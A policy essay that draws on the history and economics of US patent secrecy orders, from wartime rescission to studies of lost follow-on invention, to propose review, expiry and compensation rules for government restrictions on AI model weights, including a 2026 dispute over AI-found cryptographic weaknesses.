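Compensation would matter less if orders ended promptly. Under the U.S. Code, the commissioner must renew a peacetime order each year if the agency reports "an affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy, so the agency doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

The table shows the patent office's counts. The Federation of American Scientists published those for 2017 and, in a post, 2018, and Aftergood published those for 2020 to 2024. The figures for new and lifted orders in 2025 come from a weaker source, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web page evidently updated since its stated date, but they fit the 2024 total and the 2025 total that Hansen gives. US fiscal years end on 30 September.

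| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | Share lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 132 | 28 | 5,784 | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.6% |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 0.5% |

The last column shows the orders lifted in a year as a share of those in force when the year began. Fiscal 2017 began with 5,680 orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), and officials lifted 28, or about 0.5%. If every order had that chance of ending each year, 91% would still be in force after 20 years, the normal length of a patent, and half would still be in force after about 140 years.

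This isn't a forecast, because no real order has such a steady chance of ending. Officials lifted nearly three times as large a share of orders in 2018. The total also fell for a while after the Cold War, from 5,540 in 1994 (Federation of American Scientists, 2013), before rising to 5,081 in 2009, the most since 1996 (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). Officials can evidently reduce the number when circumstances change.

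Still, the recent record makes the annual review look like a formality. Nestor calculates that an average of 6,115 orders were in force over the five years to 2024. In those years officials imposed 674 new orders and lifted 81. In 2021 they lifted none of the 5,915 in force at the start of the year, and it is hard to believe that all those inventions were still dangerous. The agencies would also have had to renew about 6,440 orders in 2025, or 26 every working day.

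The annual review of these orders shouldn't depend on an owner's complaint, because it is supposed to protect the public as well as the owner. That holds even though many orders on the government's own inventions, such as one on an old application for a Navy sonar, probably do no harm and draw no requests to end them.

For the act's first 27 years there was no annual review at all, because Truman's declaration of emergency suspended it until March 1979.

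### The rescission of 1945

In 1945, officials lifted more than 6,500 secrecy orders, mostly in a mass rescission that November, after the Second World War ended. That was nearly four-fifths of the 8,293 in force at the end of 1944. At the pace of fiscal 2025, lifting that many would take more than 200 years.

The end of the war removed the reason for most of the orders at once, so officials in 1945 didn't need to be more careful or more generous than their successors to lift them. Under annual renewal, an official considers one invention at a time and may get blamed for releasing it, while nobody is likely to notice another year of secrecy.

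The mass rescission shows that a government can review thousands of restrictions quickly if it has to pick out the few it still needs. Several hundred orders stayed in force on national security grounds, and the total had climbed back to nearly 2,400 by 1951.

### Who should justify an AI restriction

Maune proposes a compensation board within the patent office, so that the agency that pays no longer decides the amount. Neither this proposal nor Nestor's call for better court review was about AI, so the rules for model weights below are inferences from the patent record.

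First, an agency that wants to keep a model's weights private should have to persuade somebody outside it at every renewal, such as a judge with technical advisers or a board whose members don't work for the agency. If the law made the government go to court for the first restriction, as the film-censorship rules in *Freedman v. Maryland* would, letting the agency renew it alone would make little sense.

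At each renewal, the agency should have to present new tests that compare the model with those the public can already download and take account of any defences built since the last decision. The developer should see the results and be able to answer them. Answering is easier for weights than for many military inventions, because the developer already has the model and can run its own tests. If some of the evidence is secret, the board could hear it in private and show it to the developer's security-cleared staff, much as Isaacs and Farley suggest for inventors.

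A hearing for each of 6,440 patent secrecy orders would be impractical. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an AI board might hear a few dozen cases a year at most. Thousands of cases would be a sign that the standard was too broad.

### When a restriction should end

One year is too long for some AI hazards. If open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, a restriction imposed when a closed model appears and reviewed a year later could last five to eight months after an equally capable model is free to download. A six-month term would fit hacking better.

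A restriction on hacking capabilities should end automatically unless the agency wins a renewal. A deadline gives software companies a reason to make repairs promptly, and the agency could still apply for more time if an important repair was unfinished.

Automatic expiry is more dangerous for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, because a missed renewal could lead to an irreversible release. For this kind of hazard, the end of the term should trigger a compulsory hearing, and the restriction should stay in force until the board decides. The board would need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, and the agency should pay the developer's costs for any delay the agency causes. Otherwise the exception could lead to endless renewals, as in patent law.

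A restriction should also end early if someone else publishes an equivalent model. Patent law allows an inventor to argue that an order has become futile, but the inventor has to find the evidence and convince the agency. The AI Diffusion Rule went further by exempting closed models less capable than the best open one. An AI statute could require the board to reconsider every restriction on the same type of hazard whenever a much stronger open model appears. This would copy the useful part of the 1945 rescission, which was that a single event made officials review many restrictions together.

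"Equivalent" needs a strict definition. The board should compare the withheld model with the public one on the particular hazard rather than on general benchmarks, after testers have removed both models' safeguards. It should treat them as equivalent only if the public model is at least as dangerous as the withheld one. Otherwise, small increases in risk could add up from one release to the next.

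An AI law shouldn't suspend these reviews during a national emergency. An emergency might justify adding or renewing a restriction, but it would be a poor reason to stop checking whether existing ones still have any effect.

### What the developer and the public are owed

Under the patent rules, developers that sell access to their models would find it easier to get compensation than developers that release them openly. A company that sells access to a hosted model has customers and accounts, so it could show what a government shutdown had cost. A developer that planned to give its weights away would have few lost sales to prove, even if the release would have been worth billions of dollars to other people. Users would get nothing, because only the patent applicant and people who take over the applicant's rights can claim under the statute. That would exclude a customer in the position of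 Legion, the legal software company that sued over the Fable shutdown.

Paying developers for the full value of a withheld model would create a different problem by rewarding work that governments don't want. Paying for better radar encourages people to invent something governments do want, but a company shouldn't expect a reward for building a model that can help with biological weapons. A payment based on the value of the hazardous release would also favour the developer that had done the least to filter its training data.

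It would be better for the government to pay for its own mistakes and delays. If the board found that an agency had restricted a model without good evidence, the developer should recover its provable losses and legal fees, which Constant couldn't do. Any agency that used a withheld model for its work should pay the usual price. These payments would give agencies some reason to be careful, because a needless secrecy order now costs an agency almost nothing unless the inventor proves a loss.

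Money is a poor way to compensate the public, since nobody could list everyone who would have downloaded the model. A government that withholds weights could instead require or pay the developer to provide as much access as the hazard allows, such as a cheap hosted version, access for researchers or a copy held by a trusted public body. Access should start when the restriction does, because models become outdated quickly. A remedy that arrived after nine years, as Linick's might have, would be useless.

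The public should also be able to see how the system is working. The patent office's yearly counts show how rarely officials lift an order, but not how old the orders are or why officials keep them. For AI, the board could publish the restrictions in force, with the type of hazard, the start date and the date of the last test for each. People could then ask why a restriction had gone, for example, three years without a new test.

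## Allow for leaks, earlier disclosure and other publishers

Even a fair, well-run restriction stops working once people can get the same information elsewhere. It may already be public when officials act, someone outside the law's reach may publish it, or someone else may discover it independently. Officials can't rule out any of these, so they have to estimate how long a restriction will hold and what defenders could do in that time.

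### Inventors who publish before they file

A secrecy order can only protect an invention that is still secret. The director of the NSA acknowledged this in 1979, saying that officials would never have considered an order if the inventor had published the work in a journal. Nestor, who quotes him, argues that a later change in patent law made early publication more attractive.

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, but under the America Invents Act it now generally gives the patent to the first inventor to file. Publishing an invention usually destroys the right to a patent, because a patented invention has to be new. Both the old law and the new one make an exception for inventors who disclose their own work in the year before they file.

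Nestor thinks the new exception is broader because it covers use and sales abroad as well as at home, and anything "otherwise available to the public". It also protects inventors who publish early from rivals who later publish the same idea. An inventor who fears a rival therefore has a reason to publish at once and file within the year, by which time it is too late for a secrecy order.

Nestor's strongest point is the one about rivals. The one about foreign sales is doubtful, because using or selling an invention abroad didn't count against a US patent under the old law, whereas the new law set a one-year limit. The race to file also pushes inventors in the other direction, toward filing early, because that is the safest way to beat a rival. And as Nestor accepts, inventors who want patents in China or parts of Europe should file before they publish, because those countries have much stricter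 rules.

She replies that a safeguard shouldn't depend on inventors following the ideal path, because some disclose by accident and others on purpose. That is fair, but nobody counts the inventions that escape secrecy this way, so it is hard to tell how much the new law weakened the system.

The gap would also be hard to close. Repealing the exception would hurt ordinary inventors for the sake of a handful of secrecy orders on private inventors each year. Nestor considers removing the exception only for inventions that might receive a secrecy order, but thinks this would be unfair unless the government published a usable version of its screening list. Even then, the inventor would lose the patent, but the information would stay public.

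Officials have sometimes tried to keep an invention secret after its inventors had described it in public. The Israeli computer scientists Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already presented the work to other researchers when the US patent office imposed a secrecy order in January 1987, at the Army's request. The office soon withdrew the order. In the *Progressive* case, the government gave up because a Madison newspaper published a single letter.

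### Leaked, stolen and leftover weights

Model weights can also leak before or during a restriction. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to a file-sharing copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Meta had vetted the applicants, so hazardous weights lent to approved laboratories could leak too.

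Sometimes the developer makes the mistake. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it and soon put copies back online. Neither model was very dangerous, but the same thing could happen with a more dangerous one.

Theft by a foreign government differs from a public leak because that government has good reasons not to share what it stole. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Secrecy had failed against the most important rival, but it still kept the design from almost everyone else.

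If a foreign intelligence service steals a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons, officials should keep withholding it from the public. They would have much less reason to do so if the weights were on a file-sharing network, because blocking the developer's own release would then mainly keep the model from people who obey the law. Cloud companies could still refuse to run it, which would matter most for a very large model.

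### Open releases from China

US agencies can't order DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot to keep their weights private, because these companies publish from China. An American restriction on a model can therefore become futile as soon as one of them releases something equally capable.

A much-cited example is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released the day after the US directive of June 2026, according to Lawfare. That would be 13 June, and AISI also dates the release to that month. Training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so the directive can at most have affected the timing and advertising of the release. GLM-5.2 also didn't replace everything the directive had withheld, since it was about level with closed models four months older in AISI's hacking tests.

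The future of these releases depends mostly on the Chinese government. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took this as a promise to keep releasing open models whatever the risk. He points out that Xi next spoke of the need to "ensure security and controllability", and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed.

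Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so officials evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

They also have good reasons to allow the releases. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring business to Chinese cloud companies and undercut expensive American services. Open releases also help start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve all their users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets others supply the computing power.

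Webster doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will end open releases for fear that dissidents will use the models. China already checks the identity of internet users and watches the main platforms closely, and the best open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger, though by August they evidently hadn't worried officials enough to end the releases.

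This is a persuasive account of why Beijing hadn't acted, but it doesn't give a date when Beijing might. The export controls China proposed in October suggest it was becoming more cautious about letting its best technology leave the country. American officials might also be able to influence the decision by sharing evidence that open models endanger Chinese hospitals and banks as well as foreign ones.

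American companies shorten their own lead when they sell access to closed models, because a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation) and catch up sooner than it would through its own research. A host can limit this by refusing hazardous requests, since a rival can't copy answers it never receives. But some hazardous answers may get through, and general skills such as programming will spread anyway.

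### Two secrecy orders in 1978

Another developer will almost never produce exactly the same weights, but it may well train a model with the same abilities. Mathematicians can independently make exactly the same discovery, so cryptography, the mathematics of codes, is a good test of what happens when governments try to keep a discovery secret.

In April 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions at the NSA's request. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented a cheap scrambler for radio and telephone conversations.

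The office lifted both orders within months. It lifted Davida's in June, after his university protested and the press took up the story, and Nicolai's in October, after he and his partners also went to the press. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later treated the Davida order as a mistake and the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to enforce a limit that other people had already passed.

The inventors had more support than most people under secrecy orders. Davida worked at a university, where colleagues understood the research and thought the government should not stop it. An engineer at a defence contractor would have had far less support. The protests show how hard it is to impose a secrecy order in a field with an active public research community, but they don't show that such orders usually fail.

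Inman then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member advisory committee, but could still publish in the end. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

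Some researchers took part, and the arrangement gave the NSA a chance to explain its worries. But it couldn't stop an author who refused, and it had no power over foreign researchers. Accepting these limits in return for cooperation was sensible at a time when the agency had no clear legal power to demand more.

### Secrets that other people rediscovered

While the NSA was worrying about university research, British officials were already keeping secret the field's most important idea, public-key cryptography. Older methods of encryption require two people to share a secret key before they can exchange messages. Public-key cryptography removes this step because each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private another that unlocks it.

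In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, worked out that people could send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and soon afterwards another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one. GCHQ kept this work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invented RSA, which was essentially Cocks's method and became one of the most widely used encryption systems on the internet.

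Secrecy had therefore given Britain a lead of about six years on the idea and four on RSA, but GCHQ made little early use of either. It didn't acknowledge the work until December 1997, when the idea had been public for more than 20 years. For most of the time GCHQ kept the work secret, it was protecting only the fact that it had got there first.

A discovery at IBM stayed secret for longer and did more good. In the mid-1970s the company's researchers were designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and government offices, when they found a powerful general attack on such ciphers. They strengthened the design against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. By then the stronger design had protected users for some 15 years against an attack that hardly anyone knew.

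But designers who hadn't heard of the attack couldn't defend against it. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very weak against the same attack. Secrecy helped people whose system had already been fixed, but it left other designers to repeat the mistake.

We can't infer a typical interval between a secret discovery and a public one from these examples. They come from a time when few people outside governments studied codes, and nobody knows how many such discoveries are still secret. With capable AI models doing the mathematics in several countries, the interval is likely to be shorter.

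### The findings of 2026

Anthropic at first published its AI models' cryptographic discoveries. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks. The first seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the second worked on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so criminals gained little from publication. People choosing new standards learned about HAWK's weakness before they depended on the system.

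On 30 November the company published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie the main US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic had shown the results in advance to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). The most discussed result was an attack that would need an enormous quantum computer to threaten any real system.

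The companies treated another set of discoveries very differently. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum methods.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the codes that protect the internet. The new post-quantum standards didn't have these weaknesses. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

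Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had by then asked both companies to stop such research, not just keep quiet about it, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Google had also stopped. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October.

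According to the same story, the NSA wanted to see important findings first and was considering a rule that people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. Reuters couldn't establish whether the government meant to make these proposals compulsory, or how. The sources were anonymous, and the NSA didn't comment.

The secrecy orders of 1978 denied the public inventions that would have kept their communications private. In 2026 the companies were withholding ways to break codes that people still relied on. Protecting those people is a much better reason for secrecy, provided they get a chance to switch to safer codes.

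### Whether research should stop

The strongest reason to pause research rather than keep its results secret is that nobody can steal results that don't exist. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China would take the companies' research and use it to break encryption. This fear is plausible because AI companies are largely responsible for their own security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" in a podcast and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

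Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports secrecy about some results but not a slowdown. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to act. But she argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also thinks nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is standard among cryptographers.

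In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) more bluntly calls it unwise to tell the laboratories to stop and predicts that it won't work. He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to be in charge of public communication instead of the NSA.

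A pause also does harm at home. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Another said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. The AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to hand the work over to Americans.

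A long pause is harder to defend now because organisations are choosing and installing new cryptographic systems, and it is much better to find any weakness before everyone has switched. When Anthropic published the HAWK attack in July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (codebreaking).

The companies were right to withhold working methods, but the case for a general halt is much less convincing. The request for a small team is more reasonable, provided the team keeps testing the new standards and officials let it publish attacks on systems nobody uses yet. The team would still be a target for thieves, but a few people working on isolated computers are easier to protect than a whole company.

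### What the delay can buy

A delay helps defenders only if they know they need to act, but warning them also gives attackers a clue. The agencies and companies named no broken algorithm, but the NSA told operators in its guidance which older methods to remove. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to worry about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common kind of public-key cryptography. A foreign laboratory could learn from this that a search was worthwhile and roughly where to look.

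The warning was still worth giving. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) lists several companies that brought their plans forward, including Cloudflare, which moved its target for a full switch from 2029 to 2027. Without the warning, even two years of complete silence would have ended before Cloudflare was ready.

The table compares some of these plans with the time a rival might need. It assumes, for illustration, that the American companies made their discoveries on 1 October 2026 and that a rival's general lag also applies to codebreaking. The 90-day lag is the estimate in the Reuters story, and the four- and seven-month lags are the ends of AISI's range for open models in hacking.

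| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2026 | A rival 90 days behind catches up |
| 1 February 2027 | A rival four months behind catches up |
| Early February 2027 | Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities' keys of one common older type |
| 1 May 2027 | A rival seven months behind catches up |
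| End of June 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems |

A rival 90 days behind would be ready before any of these changes, while one seven months behind would be ready after Chrome had switched. The real dates could be quite different, because a discovery depends on someone choosing the right problem and using enough computing power on it. But a delay of a few months would evidently help some defenders a lot and be too short for others.

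The benefit also depends on what the code protects. A browser uses digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. Once it stops accepting an old type of signature, a forger gains nothing by faking one, so a delay that lasts until then can protect that browser's users completely.

Encrypted messages are harder to protect. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting them to read later, and nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an adversary already has. Suppose a spy recorded a message in 2025 that will remain sensitive until 2035. Keeping the attack secret until 2028 would protect the message until then, but not for the remaining seven years. If the message contained only a password that its owner changed before 2028, the delay would be enough.

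Some of the time should go into making the next repair quicker. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect attacks to keep improving, and emphasises being able to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the whole system. An organisation that can do this in a week needs much less warning than one that takes three years.

Delaying the release of an AI model is most useful when somebody has a specific repair to make and a date for finishing it, as software companies often do. For biological threats, better screening of DNA orders could be ready fairly soon if governments required it, but vaccines against unknown viruses have no expected completion date. Withholding a model can still prevent attacks while defenses are being developed. But if an equally dangerous model is already free to download, continuing to withhold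 the first adds no protection, even if those defenses are unfinished.

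## Measure what the restriction protected and what it cost

Officials who withhold a model should check afterwards whether the delay did any good. The patent office's yearly counts of secrecy orders don't measure this, but economists have tried to work it out from old patent records. They found good evidence that secrecy held back later inventions, and much weaker evidence that it kept anything from an enemy.

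### The wartime records

Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied the secrecy orders of the Second World War. He had to rebuild the list of secret patent applications from the files of three wartime agencies. One agency had kept about 24,000 of the forms reviewers used to record their decisions, and he had two contractors transcribe them separately to catch errors.

Gross identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 applications that received secrecy orders, about three-quarters. The patent office eventually granted 6,353 of these. He also found about 19,000 applications that reviewers had considered and cleared, of which 13,131 became patents. These make a useful comparison group because a patent examiner thought each might matter to national defence. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which officials kept secret after the war.

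The orders fell heavily on a few fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that later became patents, the orders covered 45% in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. In each field's peak year, more than half of the applications were secret.

### A comparison made possible by the end of the war

Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because the reviewers tended to pick important inventions to keep secret. Other inventors would have built on those more often anyway, which could hide any harm from secrecy.

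Gross got around this by using the mass rescission of November 1945. Most secrecy orders ended together, so how long an invention stayed secret depended mainly on when the inventor had applied, and much less on how dangerous the invention was. Secret applications from 1940 took about 2.5 years longer to become patents than others in the same field, which roughly doubled the usual wait. The extra delay was about ten months for 1943 applications and too small to distinguish from zero for 1945 applications.

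Gross then looked at how often later patents cited each invention. Within each field and year, he measured the citation gap between secret patents and the rest, and checked whether it changed as secrecy periods got shorter. The method would fail if reviewers had become more selective during the war, because the later secret inventions would then have been better to start with. He found little sign of this. If reviewers had become less selective, his estimates would be too low.

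Examiners added most of the citations in this period to record related inventions, so a citation doesn't mean that the inventor had read the earlier patent. Citations do show whether people kept working along the same lines, which is what Gross wanted to know.

### Later inventions that didn't appear

Patents by inventors without government research contracts drew fewer citations the longer they were kept secret. Relative to other patents of their time, secret patents filed in 1945 drew about 1.65 times as many citations as those filed in 1940, according to the study's text, or 1.77 times as many according to a table in its appendix.

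The chance of receiving any citation changed in the same direction. Secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than patents that reviewers had cleared, but those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. We'd expect this if the secret inventions were unusually promising and several years of secrecy erased their advantage. The estimated change of about 13 points is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 22.

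Secrecy did not similarly affect how often companies cited their own earlier patents, presumably because their staff already knew about the work. Gross also found no loss for government contractors' inventions. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so their ideas still reached some of the people who could use them.

The lost citations came mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original. Within ten years the difference had faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that people didn't permanently forget the ideas. The timing is hard to determine because US patents only began to list citations in February 1947, so the record misses many inventions from the war. As a check, he traced new words from patent titles into the titles of later patents and got similar results,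 but fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents.

### Companies that left the field

Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross studied companies and other patent owners that had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in that field during the war. The larger the share of their wartime applications that became secret, the less likely they were to patent in that field afterwards. The effect lasted until at least 1960.

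Secrecy reduced later patenting most among small firms, those with fewer than 20 patents before the war. Suppose half of one small firm's applications in a field became secret, and almost none of another's did. The estimates imply that the first firm was about 34 percentage points less likely than the second to file any patent in that field between 1946 and 1950, and still 20 points less likely between 1956 and 1960. For firms of all sizes, the difference in the late 1940s was about 14 points. Firms with government research contracts showed no clear effect, probably because they had a customer for secret work.

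These firms may have stopped inventing in the field, or they may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Patent records can't distinguish the two, because they don't include inventions that nobody tried to patent. Gross thinks at least some research stopped, based on a sensible but indirect argument. Large firms are usually more willing than small ones to rely on trade secrets, so if firms had only been avoiding patents, the large ones should have reacted more.

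When officials met in August 1945 to discuss lifting the secrecy orders, several worried that a peacetime secrecy policy would lead inventors to avoid the patent system. National Cash Register risked losing patent rights in Britain because an American order stopped it from pursuing its application there. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to economically important inventions, and industry and lawyers' groups warned that this would discourage research or push it out of the patent system. These groups had an interest in saying so, but the wartime record supports their warning.

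### Products missing from a catalogue

Gross also checked whether secrecy kept products off the market. He searched five editions of the product catalogue of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents.

| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents (of 45) | Terms from other patents (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
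| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

If terms from secret patents had been as common as the others, about four would have appeared in 1944 and five in 1946. The shortfall is probably real, but it amounts to eight missing terms at one company. It also disappeared in one version of the test, when Gross allowed for small scanning errors. He points out that customers may have lost little, since other firms could have sold products that did the same job.

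The damage to whole fields is even less certain. Patenting in the fields with the most secrecy orders was growing quickly before the war and kept growing afterwards, except for a dip between 1946 and 1948. That dip coincided with the government winding down its wartime research. Secrecy may have redirected a lot of work without reducing the total much.

### What the orders protected

To test the benefit, Gross took 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents and counted how often they appeared each year in the text of non-secret patents and in books scanned by Google. Before 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from other patents. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. The use of words from patents that reviewers had cleared did not jump. Gross concludes that the policy appears to have worked as intended.

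The jump shows that these subjects stayed out of print until the end of the war, but not that secrecy orders kept them out. The military classified its own research, newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code, and the Allies had agreed in 1943 to release nothing about radar, so an engineer without a secrecy order would still have struggled to publish on radar in 1944. The government relaxed many of these restrictions at about the same time as the orders, so the test can't separate their effects.

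Some of the words also became common because of outside events. In a summary of the study, Gross gives "fission" as an example of a word that spread after the orders ended, but the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 would have put it into books whatever the patent office did.

Words in print also can't show what an enemy learned. Klaus Fuchs's spying left no trace in American books. In February 1943 the Germans recovered a British radar set from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam and could study it without a patent. A secrecy order can usefully prevent an enemy from reading about an invention, but Gross's method can't measure how much the enemy learned in other ways.

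### Secrecy under the 1951 act

The war was an unusual time, but a second study covers more recent orders. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) began with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had spent time under secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they looked at the older patents that the secret inventions had built on.

Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 have each collected three citations by 1988. That year, one inventor improves on the first antenna and receives a secrecy order, while another improves on the second and gets an ordinary patent. Other inventors can learn from the public improvement and build on it, so they will probably keep citing the second 1980 patent. If citations to the first slow down, secrecy is a likely reason.

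The researchers matched older patents by field, year, whether the owner was American, and the number of citations before the order. They used only orders that had lasted more than three years. US patent applications in that period stayed unpublished until grant, typically for about two years, so a short order added no secrecy. This left 505 older patents that secret inventions built on and 1,244 for comparison.

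While the orders lasted, the first group averaged 2.33 new citations and the comparison group 3.72. In their main model, which adjusts for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate a loss of 1.35 citations, or 41% of the average for the whole sample and about 36% of the comparison group's average. A statistical model better suited to citation counts gives a loss of 29%. The loss didn't reverse when the orders ended. With the next five years included, it was 45% in the main model and 33% in the other.

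Several checks support this result. Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected if they concealed nothing extra. The number of later patents with similar wording also fell, by roughly a quarter. Citations from more than 1,000 kilometres away dropped clearly, but those from within 500 kilometres did not, perhaps because nearby engineers could learn about the field in other ways.

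Some of the missing inventions in military fields may have existed but been under secrecy orders themselves. But citations also fell by about 38% in fields where no patent in the study had received an order. They fell by 72% among companies without defence research contracts, compared with 27% among defence contractors. As in the Second World War, people without government ties seem to have lost the most.

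The two studies complement each other, since Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy and de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared secrecy with publication. Neither measured the security benefit directly. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that American inventors did less with secret technology, and they say this shows that the act achieves its purpose of making the technology less visible. But that reduction is also the cost of secrecy, and it doesn't show whether a foreign army did less with the technology.

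### Later work from Japan, France and the United States

*The Impact of Military Technology Development on Innovation* (Kotani, Nakajima and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict these findings. It examines patents in Japan from 1916 to 1945, when Japan also kept some military inventions secret. After the first secret patent in a field, the number of ordinary patents in that field rose, even among applicants who never had a secret patent.

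This doesn't show that secrecy helps invention. The researchers used secret patents to identify fields with important military research, and did not compare that research with similar work that stayed public. Military spending and wartime demand could raise the number of patents in a field even if secrecy lowered it.

Kotani and colleagues also describe a secret patent that the Japanese navy registered in July 1917 for a wireless telephone that let both people talk at once. The patent office published only its number and title. Soon afterwards Uichi Torigata, an engineer at a government laboratory, used his own research to explain in a journal how such a telephone worked. He may have been close to publishing anyway, but learning that something is possible can encourage others to finish developing it. A regulator that announces it has withheld a model with a particular skill likewise tells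 rival developers that the skill is possible.

Vernhes (2025), in *Patent Secrecy and Defense Innovation*, studied 2,346 American and 1,152 Chinese patents that are no longer secret. Secrecy had lasted less than four years on average, and countries used it more when they felt more threatened. The average probably understates how long secrecy lasts, because it leaves out more than 6,500 American orders that are still in force. The study of the 1951 act has the same weakness, because it could include only orders that had ended. Gross's study is less affected, since officials lifted nearly all the wartime orders.

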